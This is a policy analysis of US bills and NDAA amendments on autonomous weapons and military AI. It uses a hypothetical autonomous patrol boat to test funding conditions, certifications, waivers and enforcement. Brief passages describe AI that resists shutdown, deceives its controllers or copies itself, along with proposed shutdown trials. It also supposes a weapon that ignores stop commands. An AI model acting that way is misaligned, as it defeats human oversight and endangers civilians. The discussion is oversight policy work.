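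The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (Beyer, 2026), from Representative Don Beyer, would make named people responsible for any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or AI. The two amendments, both titled *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, were meant for the House NDAA. A short one from a Michigan Republican (Barrett, 2026) would ban offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The other (Foushee, 2026) would stop the Pentagon from funding several kinds of AI.

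| Proposal | Main requirement | What Congress receives | Who certifies | If the requirement is not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coons-Reed | Reviews before development and before fielding; testing | A report every January until 2037 | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | No stated consequence |
| Slotkin | Appropriate human judgment and supervision over lethal force | Notice within five days of a waiver | Secretary of Defense, for waivers | The use is illegal without a waiver |
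| HALO Act | A commander with final control over force; two senior reviews | Five reports a year, and an attestation on weapons already in use | Secretary of Defense | The Pentagon must stop using the weapon, if it was already in use |
| Kelly | People able to understand, supervise and stop the use of force | Up to 11 reports in six years | DOT&E | The Pentagon may not field the weapon |
| Gillibrand | No autonomous weapons outside a short list of exceptions | A certification 30 days before fielding | Secretary of Defense | The Pentagon may not develop, buy or field the weapon |
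| Beyer | A named person responsible for each use of force | One report after a year | Nobody | No stated consequence |
| Barrett | Appropriate human judgment over offensive lethal force | Nothing | Nobody | No stated consequence |
| Foushee | No use of listed AI systems | One report, then a certification every year | Secretary of Defense | No money for the listed systems |

### Stopping the weapon without stopping the money

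Suppose the Navy finishes Sandpiper in 2028, and in the final tests operators manage to stop the boat in only 40 of 50 attempts.

Kelly's bill would bar the Navy from fielding the boat without DOT&E's certification, but the Navy could keep buying boats while it waited. By the time DOT&E decided, the Navy might have 30 boats in storage, and DOT&E would be under heavy pressure to approve them because they were already paid for. A condition on production money would apply before the Navy bought the boats.

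The HALO Act has a tougher rule for weapons already in use. The secretary would have to review them all and attest in writing whether each one complies. If he could not attest that a weapon complies, he would have to "immediately cease all use" of it and send Congress a plan to fix or retire it. But the same clause calls for the plan to include any justification for "continued use" in the meantime, and a secretary could cite those words to keep a weapon in service. The rule covers only weapons in use when the act takes effect, so it would not apply to Sandpiper if the Navy fielded the boat later.

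Of the six bills, Gillibrand's comes closest to a funding condition because it bans developing and buying uncertified weapons as well as fielding them. If the secretary could not certify Sandpiper, the Navy could not lawfully sign a production contract, although the money would remain in its account. But the bill has a serious drafting problem, because the secretary must certify that a weapon has completed operational testing before the Pentagon may develop it, when there is not yet a weapon to test. Section 233 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA imposed a similar requirement on the Navy's software. The certification also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including many homing missiles, so the problem would extend far beyond autonomous ones. Separate lists of requirements for development and fielding, like those in Directive 3000.09, would solve it.

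The Coons-Reed bill requires an under secretary to verify a weapon before fielding, but does not specify what happens if the Navy fields Sandpiper without that verification. The annual report might not mention the boat, because the bill requires the report to cover "the administration of this section" without listing its contents.

Under Slotkin's bill, Congress might receive no notice. The secretary must notify Congress when he waives the ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. If he decides that stopping the boat 40 times out of 50 is appropriate, he needs no waiver and so doesn't notify Congress.

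### Who signs, and who reads the report

Kelly would have the office that oversees operational tests sign the certificate, instead of the official who wants the weapon in service. That makes a doubtful certificate less likely, but the office has lost most of its staff and could delay certification.

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify the weapon alone before development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy would have no formal part in either decision. The bill calls the directive's process a "predecessor", which suggests that the new reviews would replace it. If so, the law would require fewer senior officials to agree than Pentagon policy does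 now, and the deciding official would be the one in charge of developing new technology. The HALO Act keeps all three officials at both stages.

The bills also differ in whether their reports would go directly to the appropriators, who write the Pentagon's spending bill. Coons-Reed, Kelly and Slotkin would send their main documents to the congressional defense committees, which include the appropriators. The HALO Act would send its reports to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees, and Beyer's single report would go to the armed services committees, so the appropriators would have to get these reports from colleagues. Foushee's documents would go to the "appropriate congressional committees", a term her amendment does not define.

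One of the HALO Act's reports would be very useful to appropriators. Every six months the secretary would have to name each fielded weapon that he could not certify, identify the requirement it failed, justify keeping it in the field, and give a timetable for fixing it. Congress could use that list as a funding condition by barring new purchases of any weapon on it.

Kelly asks for a summary of autonomous weapons and the steps taken to comply. Beyer's report would describe the Pentagon's procedures and the extent to which they had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That would help answer the complaint that human control slows the military down, but a bare count would be misleading because some delays are the rule's main benefit, such as when an officer delays a strike long enough to see that the target is a ferry.

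Congress can also check a secretary's report more easily if it has other sources. Kelly's bill would set up a central record of malfunctions and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, and require a classified briefing for the defence committees at least twice a year. It would also protect operators who report concerns from reprisal. The HALO Act has similar provisions. If operators had recorded a dozen cases in which Sandpiper ignored a stop command, it would be much riskier to sign a certificate stating that it always obeyed.

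### Which weapons and software the bills cover

The Coons-Reed bill would finally define "appropriate levels of human judgment" in law, though the definition is not very helpful. It puts a weapon at Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. These levels describe how dangerous a weapon is but don't specify what its operator has to do. Coons and Reed's summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes a system that scales human oversight to risk. However, the bill's text requires the same reviews for weapons at both levels. The higher level adds a duty only for AI capabilities, which need a privacy assessment.

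Kelly's standard, "ultimate human responsibility", is more concrete. It means a commander or operator can understand the weapon's situation, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure it complies with the law. But the bill repeatedly adds "when appropriate given system design" to the parts about supervising and stopping a weapon. The Army could argue that nobody can supervise a loitering munition after jamming cuts its radio link, so supervision is not appropriate for that design. In addition, the certification rule applies only to weapons that can attack "without human supervision", so the Navy might avoid it by describing Sandpiper as supervised.

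Sandpiper would be harder to exempt under the HALO Act. Like the directive, the act exempts some supervised base-defence weapons from senior review, but it withdraws the exemption if the area where the weapon may attack includes densely populated places or essential civilian infrastructure. A busy commercial harbour would probably count, and the Navy would then have to show that the boat can tell military targets from civilian ones in cluttered surroundings.

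Barrett's amendment covers only "offensive" lethal force, so the Navy could avoid the ban by describing harbour patrol as defensive. Senator Kennedy made the same objection to the proposed limits on the war with Iran. Barrett's text also seems hastily edited, since it opens with "Except as provided in subsection (b)", but subsection (b) contains a definition and no exception.

Two bills clearly deal with software that recommends targets, which the directive largely leaves out. Gillibrand's bill would treat target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or a more senior official would have to approve it in writing, after realistic testing and a legal review. The Pentagon would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards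 in extraordinary circumstances. If the Pentagon put all target-recommendation software in one category, Congress might hear about the first program and none of the later ones.

Beyer's solution is simpler. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to check each target against a second source, or against data that did not come exclusively from AI. An officer who receives a proposed target from image-recognition software might ask a scout to confirm it. This would catch many errors that an officer who trusts the software would miss. But it would take time, and a second source might repeat the first one's mistake. The loose wording could also allow another AI program to serve as the "secondary source", because the words "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" may apply only to the data.

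### A vote in Congress for each new weapon

If an autonomous weapon did not fit any of Gillibrand's exceptions, the Pentagon would need Congress to approve it by name. The secretary would submit a request explaining why no semi-autonomous weapon could do the job, where and when the autonomous weapon would operate, and how people would exercise judgment over it. Members would have 30 days to introduce a joint resolution. It would leave committee after at most 20 days, and the Senate could debate it for no more than 10 hours. Approval would last three years.

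This is the strictest form of control in any of the bills. It would work even if the Pentagon interpreted "human judgment" very loosely, because inaction by Congress would count as refusal. It would also involve the president, since a joint resolution goes to him for signature.

The bill requires Congress to name the system and its authorised missions, but it also prescribes the text of the resolution, which members may not amend and which gives only the date of the secretary's request. The missions and limits would be in the request's classified annex, so the public could learn that Congress had approved "the autonomous weapon system described in the request" without learning what it was.

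### Foushee's ban on spending

Foushee's amendment opens with "None of the funds" and covers money from the NDAA "or otherwise made available for the Department of Defense". The Pentagon could not use that money to develop, buy, deploy or operate:

- AI for domestic surveillance that would need a warrant if police did it, or that would violate privacy rules;
- advanced AI that the secretary has found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control;
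- AI or weapons that would enable the autonomous or semi-autonomous use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- advanced AI that can do certain things without human authorisation, such as resisting shutdown, deceiving the people who control it, copying itself or greatly improving its own abilities.

The part of the ban covering AI that the secretary considers too risky would not apply to a system until he examined it. He would have a year to write criteria and a testing protocol, but no deadline for examining any particular system.

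The last item needs no finding by the secretary and is very broad, covering any advanced system that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" behave in one of the listed ways. People can retrain almost any capable language model to deceive, so the ban, read literally, might cover most of the large models the Pentagon uses. Because the amendment also has no waiver, Pentagon lawyers would have a strong reason to look for a narrower reading. The amendment does protect lawful uses of AI for cyber defence, and it does not change the secretary's authority over lawful foreign intelligence.

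"Advanced" means that developers used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train the system, or that it passes certain performance tests. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times that many. Sandpiper's recognition software would probably fall well short. A processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 32 years to reach the limit, but engineers could train a program to recognise small boats in far less time. The amendment also leaves Directive 3000.09 unaffected. So the only proposal tied to funding would restrict chatbots and AI agents more than it would restrict a boat that picks its own targets.

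The annual certification adds little. The secretary would certify that the bans "remain appropriately calibrated to current risk", which is an opinion about the law. He would not be certifying compliance, so he could sign honestly even while a Pentagon office was breaking the bans. Signing or refusing to sign would not change how much money was available.

The dates are awkward too. If the amendment had become law on 18 December 2026, the secretary's first report would have been due on 16 June 2027 and his first certification a year later. He would have had until 18 December 2027 to set up the process for deciding which systems are too risky, but fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027. The wording seems to cover other years' money, but if lawyers decided that it covered only fiscal 2027, that part of the ban could end before the secretary had used it.

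A fence could use Foushee's idea with fewer problems. Congress might hold back money for deploying a particular AI agent until independent testers report that staff could shut it down in all of a set number of trials, including some that gave the agent a reason to resist. The Pentagon would know which system the clause covered and how to get the money released.

### What reached the floor

The House Rules Committee lists the amendments that members may offer to the House NDAA on the floor, and in July it allowed no others. Members had submitted more than 1,300, judging by the numbers the committee assigned. Foushee's was number 1143.

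House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a floor guide, lists the amendments up for debate. The list is alphabetical by sponsor from No. 46 on, and it goes from Foster to Fry without Foushee. It includes Barrett's amendment on aircraft collision avoidance but not his AI amendment. The House therefore probably voted on neither Foushee's amendment nor Barrett's AI amendment. The Rules Committee seems to have kept both off the floor, so their failure is little evidence of how many members would have supported them.

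Section 1524 of the House NDAA requires a report every six months on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The House adopted by voice vote an amendment from Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, that would have the Pentagon publish an unclassified summary of each report "to the maximum extent practicable".

In the same package, members accepted an amendment from Representative Andy Biggs that would automatically cut discretionary budget authority by 0.5% if the Pentagon, a military department or a defence agency failed to perform an audit. On the $1.072 trillion in the House appropriations bill, the cut would be about $5.4 billion. The amendment shows that a reporting duty backed by a financial penalty can pass the House, but it is weak evidence that the House would do the same for AI, since members approved dozens of amendments together without a recorded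 vote.

A cut of that kind would have to be larger to matter to a single programme. For Sandpiper, 0.5% of $80 million is $400,000, and the Navy might rather lose that than delay the boat. A cut is also permanent, while the Navy can recover fenced money by producing the report.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, six of the Senate Armed Services Committee's seven subcommittees and then the full committee worked on the Senate version in closed session, before the committee approved it 18 to 9 on 10 June. The public therefore did not hear senators debate which parts of the Coons-Reed bill to keep. None of the six funding limits from S. 4784 described earlier depends on the rules for autonomous weapons, though the committee was willing to withhold travel money to get a report on wargaming.

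### Fixed rules and flexible ones

The main argument for putting these rules into law is that a secretary can rewrite a directive alone, and the bills differ greatly in how much they protect against this. Slotkin's bill cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, so a later version could not lower the standard for the uses the bill governs. Barrett's amendment cites the directive "or any successor regulation" and takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the same source. If the Pentagon adopted a narrower definition, the law would narrow too.

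Coons and Reed also dispute the idea that rules slow the military down. They write that oversight "is not a brake on adoption" but what makes confident adoption possible. This is plausible, since sailors who have seen Sandpiper obey a stop command in hundreds of trials are more likely to use it, and a single attack on a ferry could end the programme. But their summary offers no evidence of how often oversight has this effect, and a programme manager waiting months for a signature would reasonably call it a brake. Their bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of AI and autonomy as far as practicable, alongside rigorous human oversight. These aims can conflict, and a manager who was refused approval could cite the first to challenge the decision.

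In his January memo, Hegseth argues the opposite, that moving too slowly is the greater danger. Critics who agree can point to real faults in the bills. If Gillibrand's test-before-development rule became law as written, only Congress could correct it, and disputes unrelated to AI have kept Congress from finishing this year's NDAA. The Pentagon could correct the same mistake in one of its own directives in weeks.

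Fixed technical provisions also go out of date. Foushee's limit of 10²³ operations would still cover a large harmless model, but would miss a dangerous one that a developer had trained more efficiently, unless that model passed one of the performance thresholds. The HALO Act ties weapons to the responsible AI plan as it stood on 1 January 2025, so the legal minimum leaves out better testing methods developed since then.

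Other critics think the bills are too weak. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive inadequate, and the same objection applies to a bill that only turns the directive's standard into law. Barrett's amendment would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement but leave the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. Even Gillibrand's bill, the strictest on weapons, excludes individuals from the term "materiel target" but includes military vessels. A supervised weapon could therefore attack a crewed boat under the base-defence exception and kill the people aboard.

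The law should probably specify the things a secretary would be most tempted to change, such as who signs, what evidence they attach and who receives it. Technical details can stay in regulations. For example, a law can require a test of whether operators can stop a weapon in time without setting the number of seconds they get.

### Rules that expire

The Institute for Law and AI has proposed a compromise in which fixed rules expire after one or two years. Congress would have to look at them again, and a mistake would not last long. Members who doubt a rule might also be more willing to vote for it if it were temporary.

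One year is too short for most of these bills. The HALO Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the secretary would have another 180 days to review the weapons already in use. If the act expired after 365 days, the order to stop using weapons that failed would last for as little as five days. Kelly's first report would be due on the day his act expired, and the testing standards that DOT&E must publish within 18 months would never be due.

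A two-year rule is better because the HALO Act's rule would then have about a year to work, and Congress would receive Kelly's first three reports. But weapons often take longer than two years to develop, so a programme manager could wait for the rule to expire. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the Navy could avoid it by fielding Sandpiper in January 2029.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on what expires. When a restriction lapses, the Pentagon gains freedom without Congress having to act. Gillibrand's bill instead makes the permission lapse after three years, so the Pentagon loses the right to use the weapon if Congress does nothing. To renew it, the secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits. Because Congress struggles to pass even its annual defence bill, whether the restriction or the permission expires could matter more than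 how many years it lasts.

The second-source check is the only part of Beyer's bill that would expire. It would end after five years, when software might be reliable enough to do without it, but commanders would stay responsible for the use of force. Congress could do the same with Foushee's bill, keeping the ban but letting the computing limit lapse unless someone updates it.

Funding conditions already work partly like this, because most apply to one year's funding. Congress could put the duty to certify Sandpiper into permanent law and attach the financial penalty each year in the NDAA or the appropriations bill. If the tests were badly designed, members could change the condition in the next bill. If they forgot to renew it, the Navy would still be required to provide the certificate, but it could build more boats without one.

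## What happens when a condition is breached

Congress can make Sandpiper's production money depend on a report or a certificate, but the Navy might send the document late, leave parts out or make false statements in it. It might also report honestly that the boat doesn't meet the standard. The wording of the clause determines whether the money then stays frozen. If officials spend frozen money anyway, whether they are punished depends mostly on the executive branch.

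### Late, incomplete, false or honest

The Sandpiper clause could be written to release the money when the Secretary of the Navy submits a report on whether operators can stop the boat, or only when the secretary certifies that they can.

| What the Navy does | If the clause asks for a report | If the clause asks for a certification of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the document late | The Navy must wait | The Navy must wait |
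| Leaves out required contents | The Navy should wait, but may decide that it sent enough | The same |
| Makes a false statement | The Navy can spend until someone finds out, and perhaps afterwards | The same |
| Admits that the boat fails | The Navy can spend | The Navy must wait |

A late report breaks no spending law by itself. The Navy breaches the condition only if it signs a contract before the report arrives.

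An incomplete report causes more argument because someone has to judge what is missing. If the clause requires DOT&E's test report and the Navy sends a summary, Navy lawyers could call the summary sufficient and the Navy could sign the contract the next day. The committees could only object afterwards. Congress can reduce this risk by listing each required attachment and starting any waiting period only when the last one arrives.

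Typical clauses don't mention false reports. A separate criminal law covers knowingly false statements in documents that officials must submit to Congress, but an honest mistake, such as citing tests of the wrong software version, is not a crime. A clause could deal with both by barring new contracts from when DOT&E or the inspector general finds a serious error until the secretary corrects it.

If a clause asks only for a report on the trials, the Navy fully satisfies it by reporting that operators failed to stop the boat in 10 of 50 trials. Such a clause is still useful because Congress learns of the failures, the Navy has no financial reason to hide them, and members can act on them in the next bill. Requiring success makes the condition stronger but tempts the secretary to sign an overly favorable certificate. For something as basic as stopping a weapon, requiring success is probably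 worth that risk if DOT&E's unaltered figures come with the certificate.

### When spending becomes illegal

The Antideficiency Act, a group of laws dating from 1870, protects Congress's control of the Treasury. Its central rule, in section 1341 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, forbids officials to spend or commit more than the amount "available in an appropriation" for a purpose. If Congress gives the Navy $80 million but bars production contracts until a certificate arrives, the amount available for production is zero until then, and any production contract signed before the certificate arrives would violate the Act, however much money is in the account.

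The Justice Department's *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act to a Violation of a Condition* (2001) concluded that breaking a condition in an appropriations act generally violates the Antideficiency Act. The agency head must then report the violation to the president and Congress and send a copy to GAO. The officials responsible face discipline, which can include suspension without pay or dismissal. A court can punish a knowing and wilful violation with a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

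Congress added the criminal penalties in 1905, but the Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026).

Lesser penalties are rare too. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarises nine agency reports, two of them about missed notices to Congress. In one, the Labor Department moved $498,095 into an apprenticeship programme in September 2017 without first telling the appropriators. It reported this in October 2024 and disciplined nobody because it could not identify who was responsible. In a larger case, the Army National Guard overspent its bonus money by $102 million, and its director verbally counselled the responsible official.

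Agencies described most of these violations as unintentional, so the mild response is not surprising. The Act may still deter a career contracting officer, who could be fired for signing something plainly illegal, but a secretary acting on the president's orders has much less to fear from it.

### Why it matters which bill contains the fence

The Justice Department reads the Antideficiency Act more narrowly when a restriction comes from a law other than an appropriations act. In 2007, its *Use of Appropriated Funds to Provide Light Refreshments to Non-Federal Participants* considered refreshments at Environmental Protection Agency conferences and concluded that breaking a general ban on such spending that was not in an appropriations act did not by itself violate the Antideficiency Act.

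GAO's *Antideficiency Act--Applicability to Statutory Prohibitions on the Use of Appropriations* (2009) rejects the Justice Department's view. GAO reasoned that if any law forbids a purchase, no money is available for it. As an example, it cited a ban on Pentagon propaganda spending, which Congress had included in each year's appropriations act and in 2008 made permanent in the NDAA. Under the Justice Department's view, the Pentagon would have had to report a breach of the temporary ban but not of the permanent one.

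The dispute affects AI because section 233 and the Senate's proposed travel limits belong to the NDAA, which is not an appropriations act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the reporting rules for agencies. Its *Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025) tells agencies to consult OMB about restrictions in laws other than appropriations acts, and refers them to the 2007 opinion. A Navy breach of section 233 would still be illegal, but the Navy could argue that it owed Congress no violation report and that its officials faced none of the Antideficiency Act's penalties.

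Appropriators could largely close this gap by adding one sentence to their own bill that bars spending its money on Sandpiper "except in accordance with" the NDAA section. Congress could also order OMB, which must approve a plan for releasing money before an agency can spend it, to copy the condition into a footnote in that plan. OMB counts spending that breaks such a footnote as a violation of the Act, but this approach would depend on OMB to add the footnote.

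### The Guantánamo transfer of 2014

Congress used the "in accordance with" wording for detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and the Pentagon broke the condition within months.

Section 1035 of the fiscal 2014 NDAA let the Secretary of Defense transfer a detainee abroad after making certain security findings. It also required him to notify eight committees at least 30 days before the transfer and explain his reasons. Section 8111 of that year's defence appropriations act barred the use of its money for any transfer "except in accordance with section 1035".

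On 31 May 2014 the Pentagon transferred five Taliban detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, whom the Taliban had held for almost five years. The secretary's letters to the committees were dated the same day. Senate staff said committee leaders heard by telephone that day or the next and received the letters on 2 June.

Nine Republican senators asked GAO for a legal opinion. GAO's *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014), issued on 21 August, found that the Pentagon had violated section 8111. The Pentagon had committed $988,400 from an Army operations account to the transfer. Without the notice, none of that money was legally available, so the Pentagon had also violated the Antideficiency Act.

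The Pentagon argued that section 8111 barred only unlawful transfers. It said that the secretary's findings made this transfer lawful, and that nothing in section 1035 made it unlawful for lack of notice. GAO replied that section 8111 referred to all of section 1035, and that the Pentagon's reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon also argued that the requirement was unconstitutional in this case, but GAO took no position on that.

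In a public response reproduced in *Administration Response to GAO Report on Bergdahl* (Wittes, 2014), the Pentagon said that the recovery was lawful, that there had been only a "fleeting opportunity" to save Bergdahl, and that officials had consulted the Justice Department before deciding. Any prosecution would therefore have had to come from the department that had advised on the exchange.

The consequences were political. In 2015 House Republicans planned to freeze about $500 million, a quarter of the defense secretary's office budget, until the Pentagon handed over documents about the Bergdahl exchange (*House panel threatens defense funding over Bergdahl probe*, 2015). The Miami Herald reported that the House draft also tightened the notice rule and cited GAO's finding.

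That December, the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the transfer had broken several laws and that the Pentagon had misled the committee (Poplin, 2015, *It's Bowe Bergdahl Day*). The committee's Democrats agreed that the administration had disobeyed the notice law but dismissed the wider conclusions as "accusatory speculation", according to an account quoted in *DOD GC on Bergdahl Swap* (Blackman, 2015). The NDAA for fiscal 2016 then added new limits on transfers (Congressional Research Service, *Wartime Detention Provisions in Recent Defense Authorization Legislation*).

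GAO took ten weeks to answer the senators, and by then its opinion could not undo the exchange. Similarly, if the Navy sent uncertified Sandpipers on a weekend mission, the mission would be over before GAO had written to ask about it. A production contract is easier to police because the work takes months or years and the builder has its own reasons to worry about whether the contract is legal.

### Who decides that someone broke the law

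In 2014, OMB's rules required agencies to report any violation GAO found, even if they disagreed, and to explain their position. In June 2019, OMB changed the rules so that an agency reports a violation only if, after consulting OMB, it agrees that one occurred. GAO (2019) responded that it would tell Congress itself whenever an agency failed to report.

The 2025 rules also discourage agencies from asking GAO for decisions on spending questions, and require OMB, the White House budget office, to clear every violation report before it goes to Congress. If Navy lawyers found that a Sandpiper contract had breached a condition, the Navy could not send Congress its formal report under these rules until OMB had cleared it.

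OMB argues that GAO's legal opinions cannot bind the executive because GAO belongs to the legislative branch. OMB's director, Russell Vought, repeated the point in March 2026 in guidance on agencies' financial controls (Nextgov's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance*, 2026). GAO can only find violations and publicise them, and it depends on agencies for information. When GAO examined whether the Energy Department had overspent in fiscal 2025, it asked the department and OMB for their views and recorded that it was still missing a response. It concluded only that the department should report a violation if it had spent more than Congress appropriated (E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*). An inquiry into Sandpiper could also end in a conditional finding, since the Navy would hold the contracts and the test logs.

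The government shutdown of autumn 2025 tested the Act more severely. President Trump had the Pentagon pay troops with unspent money from research, procurement and housing accounts. Democratic-leaning lawyers called this an unprecedented violation. The administration replied that the money was still available and that its purpose was reasonably related to military pay. Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025) judged a prosecution of Hegseth highly unlikely because Trump and Vought considered the payments legal.

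David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Roll Call that both of the Act's remedies, prosecution and discipline, depend on agencies under tight White House control. He told Axios that the criminal penalties, long the Act's strength, had become its weakness (*Trump shutdown workarounds test a 150-year-old law*, 2025).

A later administration could still prosecute, because the time limit for federal crimes is generally five years. If an official knowingly broke Sandpiper's condition in March 2028, prosecutors would have until March 2033, about two months after the next presidential term ends. But the Biden administration apparently did not try to prosecute violations that GAO had found in the 2018–19 shutdown. Super considers those violations less serious than the recent ones, so the Biden administration's inaction may be a poor guide to what a future administration would do.

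### Why courts seldom help

A person who sues the government needs standing, which generally means showing a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. Someone who lives near the harbour and fears Sandpiper would struggle to show such an injury before an accident. Members of Congress have trouble too, because the Supreme Court has generally found that Congress lacks the kind of injury needed to sue the executive. GAO noted that in April 2014 a federal court dismissed a Guantánamo detainee's challenge to section 1035 for lack of standing.

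Even a plaintiff with standing might need a "private right of action", meaning that the law allows private people to enforce it in court. Without one, Super said, federal employees might at most win the right to refuse to make improper payments themselves, but they could not stop the government from making them.

Plaintiffs can sometimes sue instead under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows challenges to unlawful agency decisions. Federal unions did this in 2025 to challenge layoffs planned for the shutdown, arguing that the layoffs would require money Congress had not appropriated. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. Super doubted that the case would settle whether private parties can enforce the Antideficiency Act.

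For Sandpiper, the most plausible plaintiff may be a rival boatbuilder, because losing a contract is an ordinary business injury. But a rival would sue to win work and might drop the case if the Navy gave it some. It would have no particular interest in whether operators can stop the boat.

### What Congress can do by itself

Congress can cut the programme in the next appropriations bill, but this is slow. If the Navy broke the condition in November 2027, early in fiscal 2028, the cut would normally begin in October 2028. Procurement money from earlier years would still be available unless Congress passed another law to take it back. More fundamentally, as Super points out, withholding appropriations doesn't work against an administration that is willing to spend without them.

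The Senate can put pressure on the Pentagon sooner by delaying nominees. A single senator can place a hold, which is an objection to a quick vote, and the majority can decline to schedule a vote at all. From January, the Democratic majority could keep a nominee for a senior Navy post waiting until the test report arrives. But the delay might leave no one in the job responsible for fixing the problem.

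Congress can also limit officials' travel money, as the Senate is trying to do to Hegseth for a second year.

All these measures depend on the administration wanting the money or the nominee, and it may not. Ford and Lindgrensavage (2026) report in *Breaking Down OMB's Growing Use of Category C* that OMB has led a campaign since January 2025 to withhold money from programmes the administration disfavours. A fence around such a programme would let the administration keep the money frozen by never sending the report. That is another reason to keep testing money outside a fence.

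### Suspending Sandpiper

A fault may also appear after a weapon is in service. Suppose the Navy certifies Sandpiper in 2028, orders 40 boats and sends the first 12 to patrol a harbour. If a software update then leaves operators unable to stop the boat in one trial out of five, the certificate lapses and the law suspends the whole programme.

The Navy's contracting officer sends the builder a stop-work order. The usual clause in federal contracts allows a stop of up to 90 days, or longer if the builder agrees. Before that period ends, the Navy must either let the work resume or terminate it.

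Meanwhile the builder still has to pay for its yard and skilled workers. If that costs $1.5 million a month, the builder could claim $4.5 million for a three-month stop, and it could sue because an unpaid bill is an obvious injury. But if the law barred all spending on Sandpiper, the Navy might owe money that it could not legally pay. The Justice Department suggested in 2001 that lawyers could read a new mid-year ban as still allowing payment for work already done under earlier contracts. That reading doesn't settle who pays for idle time after the ban begins, so the clause should expressly allow the Navy to pay suspension costs.

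Sailors would keep their pay during the suspension because it comes from a separate account. The engineers who have to correct the software may depend on Sandpiper's research money, so the suspension must exempt their work. The builder's welders may find other jobs, and replacing them could take longer than the suspension.

The 12 boats in the harbour need their own rule. If the law bars the Navy from operating them as of midnight, a literal reading would forbid even buying fuel to bring them home. The clause should allow recovery, storage and security repairs. The commander would then have to guard the harbour with crewed boats, or switch off Sandpiper's ability to attack by itself and have sailors steer the boats remotely.

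Some laws and contracts allow a cure period, a set time to correct a fault before the penalty begins. Thirty days would be reasonable if the Navy had left an annex out of its report, but far too long for a boat that ignores one stop command in five, because the boat could hit a ferry in that time.

To end the suspension, the Navy must test the corrected software from the beginning. Suppose the correction takes 45 days, 299 new trials take 30, DOT&E's report takes 30, and Congress has 30 to read the new certificate. The suspension would last 135 days and could cost $6.75 million in claims. The stop-work order lasts only 90 days, so it would expire 45 days before the suspension ended, and 15 days before even without the wait for Congress. The Navy would have to persuade the builder to extend the order or else terminate the contract.

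### Stopping only part of the programme

Congress can choose a narrower penalty that costs less.

| What the law stops | The builder | The 12 boats on patrol | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Stops work | Return to port | Claims from the builder and a gap in the harbour's defences |
| New purchases | Finishes the 40 boats on order | Keep patrolling | Faulty boats stay in use |
| New deployments | Finishes the 40 boats on order | Keep patrolling | Faulty boats stay in use, and 28 more go into storage |
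| Autonomous attacks | Finishes the 40 boats on order | Patrol under remote control | More work for sailors, and jamming can cut the link |

Halting new purchases is a suitable response to a late report, because it gives the Navy a reason to finish it without taking any boats out of service. It is a poor response to a failed stop test, because the danger comes from boats the Navy already has.

For that failure, the law should stop autonomous attacks at once. Whether production should also stop depends on the fault. If the problem is in the software, the builder can keep making hulls and the Navy can install the corrected version later. If it is in the radio receiver, each new boat adds to the repair bill.

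A halt to purchases has almost no effect on software, because the Navy can copy what it already owns. A halt to deployments works better, provided it covers new missions as well as new boats. Otherwise the Navy could take software approved for watching a harbour from 12 boats and use it on the same boats to choose targets.

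## Waivers, presidential objections and money out of reach

A law meant to halt Sandpiper after a failed stop test might not work. The secretary might waive the requirement, the president might refuse to treat it as binding, or the Navy might pay for the boats with money the clause does not cover.

### Who may waive a requirement, and for how long

The model clause for Sandpiper has no waiver, so if an enemy attacked the harbour a week before DOT&E finished its report, the Navy would need an act of Congress to use the boats. Waivers are usually justified by emergencies like this, but they also give officials less reason to stretch a vague standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". An official who cannot waive that standard can decide that very little judgment is appropriate without telling anyone. If the law allows a waiver but requires officials to notify Congress when they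 use it, Congress learns of the exception.

| Requirement | Who may waive it | Ground | Time limit | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: senior reviews | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | None | Within 30 days, under a separate law |
| AI Guardrails Act: appropriate human judgment and supervision over lethal force | Secretary of Defense, in person | Extraordinary circumstances, plus an error rate no worse than trained operators' | One year, renewable | Within five days |
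| Barrett amendment, first version: appropriate human judgment over offensive lethal force | Secretary of Defense | Imminent threat to national security | None | Within five days |
| Coons-Reed bill: updated legal review | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Real-world conflict or compelling national interest | Unclear | None |

According to AGORA's copy, the directive's waiver covers only the senior approvals and the list of things those officials verify. The directive's testing rules and the service's own legal review stay in force, although the three officials no longer have to check that the service followed them. Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask for a waiver. If the under secretary for policy refused to approve Sandpiper, the under secretary for acquisition could ask the deputy secretary to skip the review.

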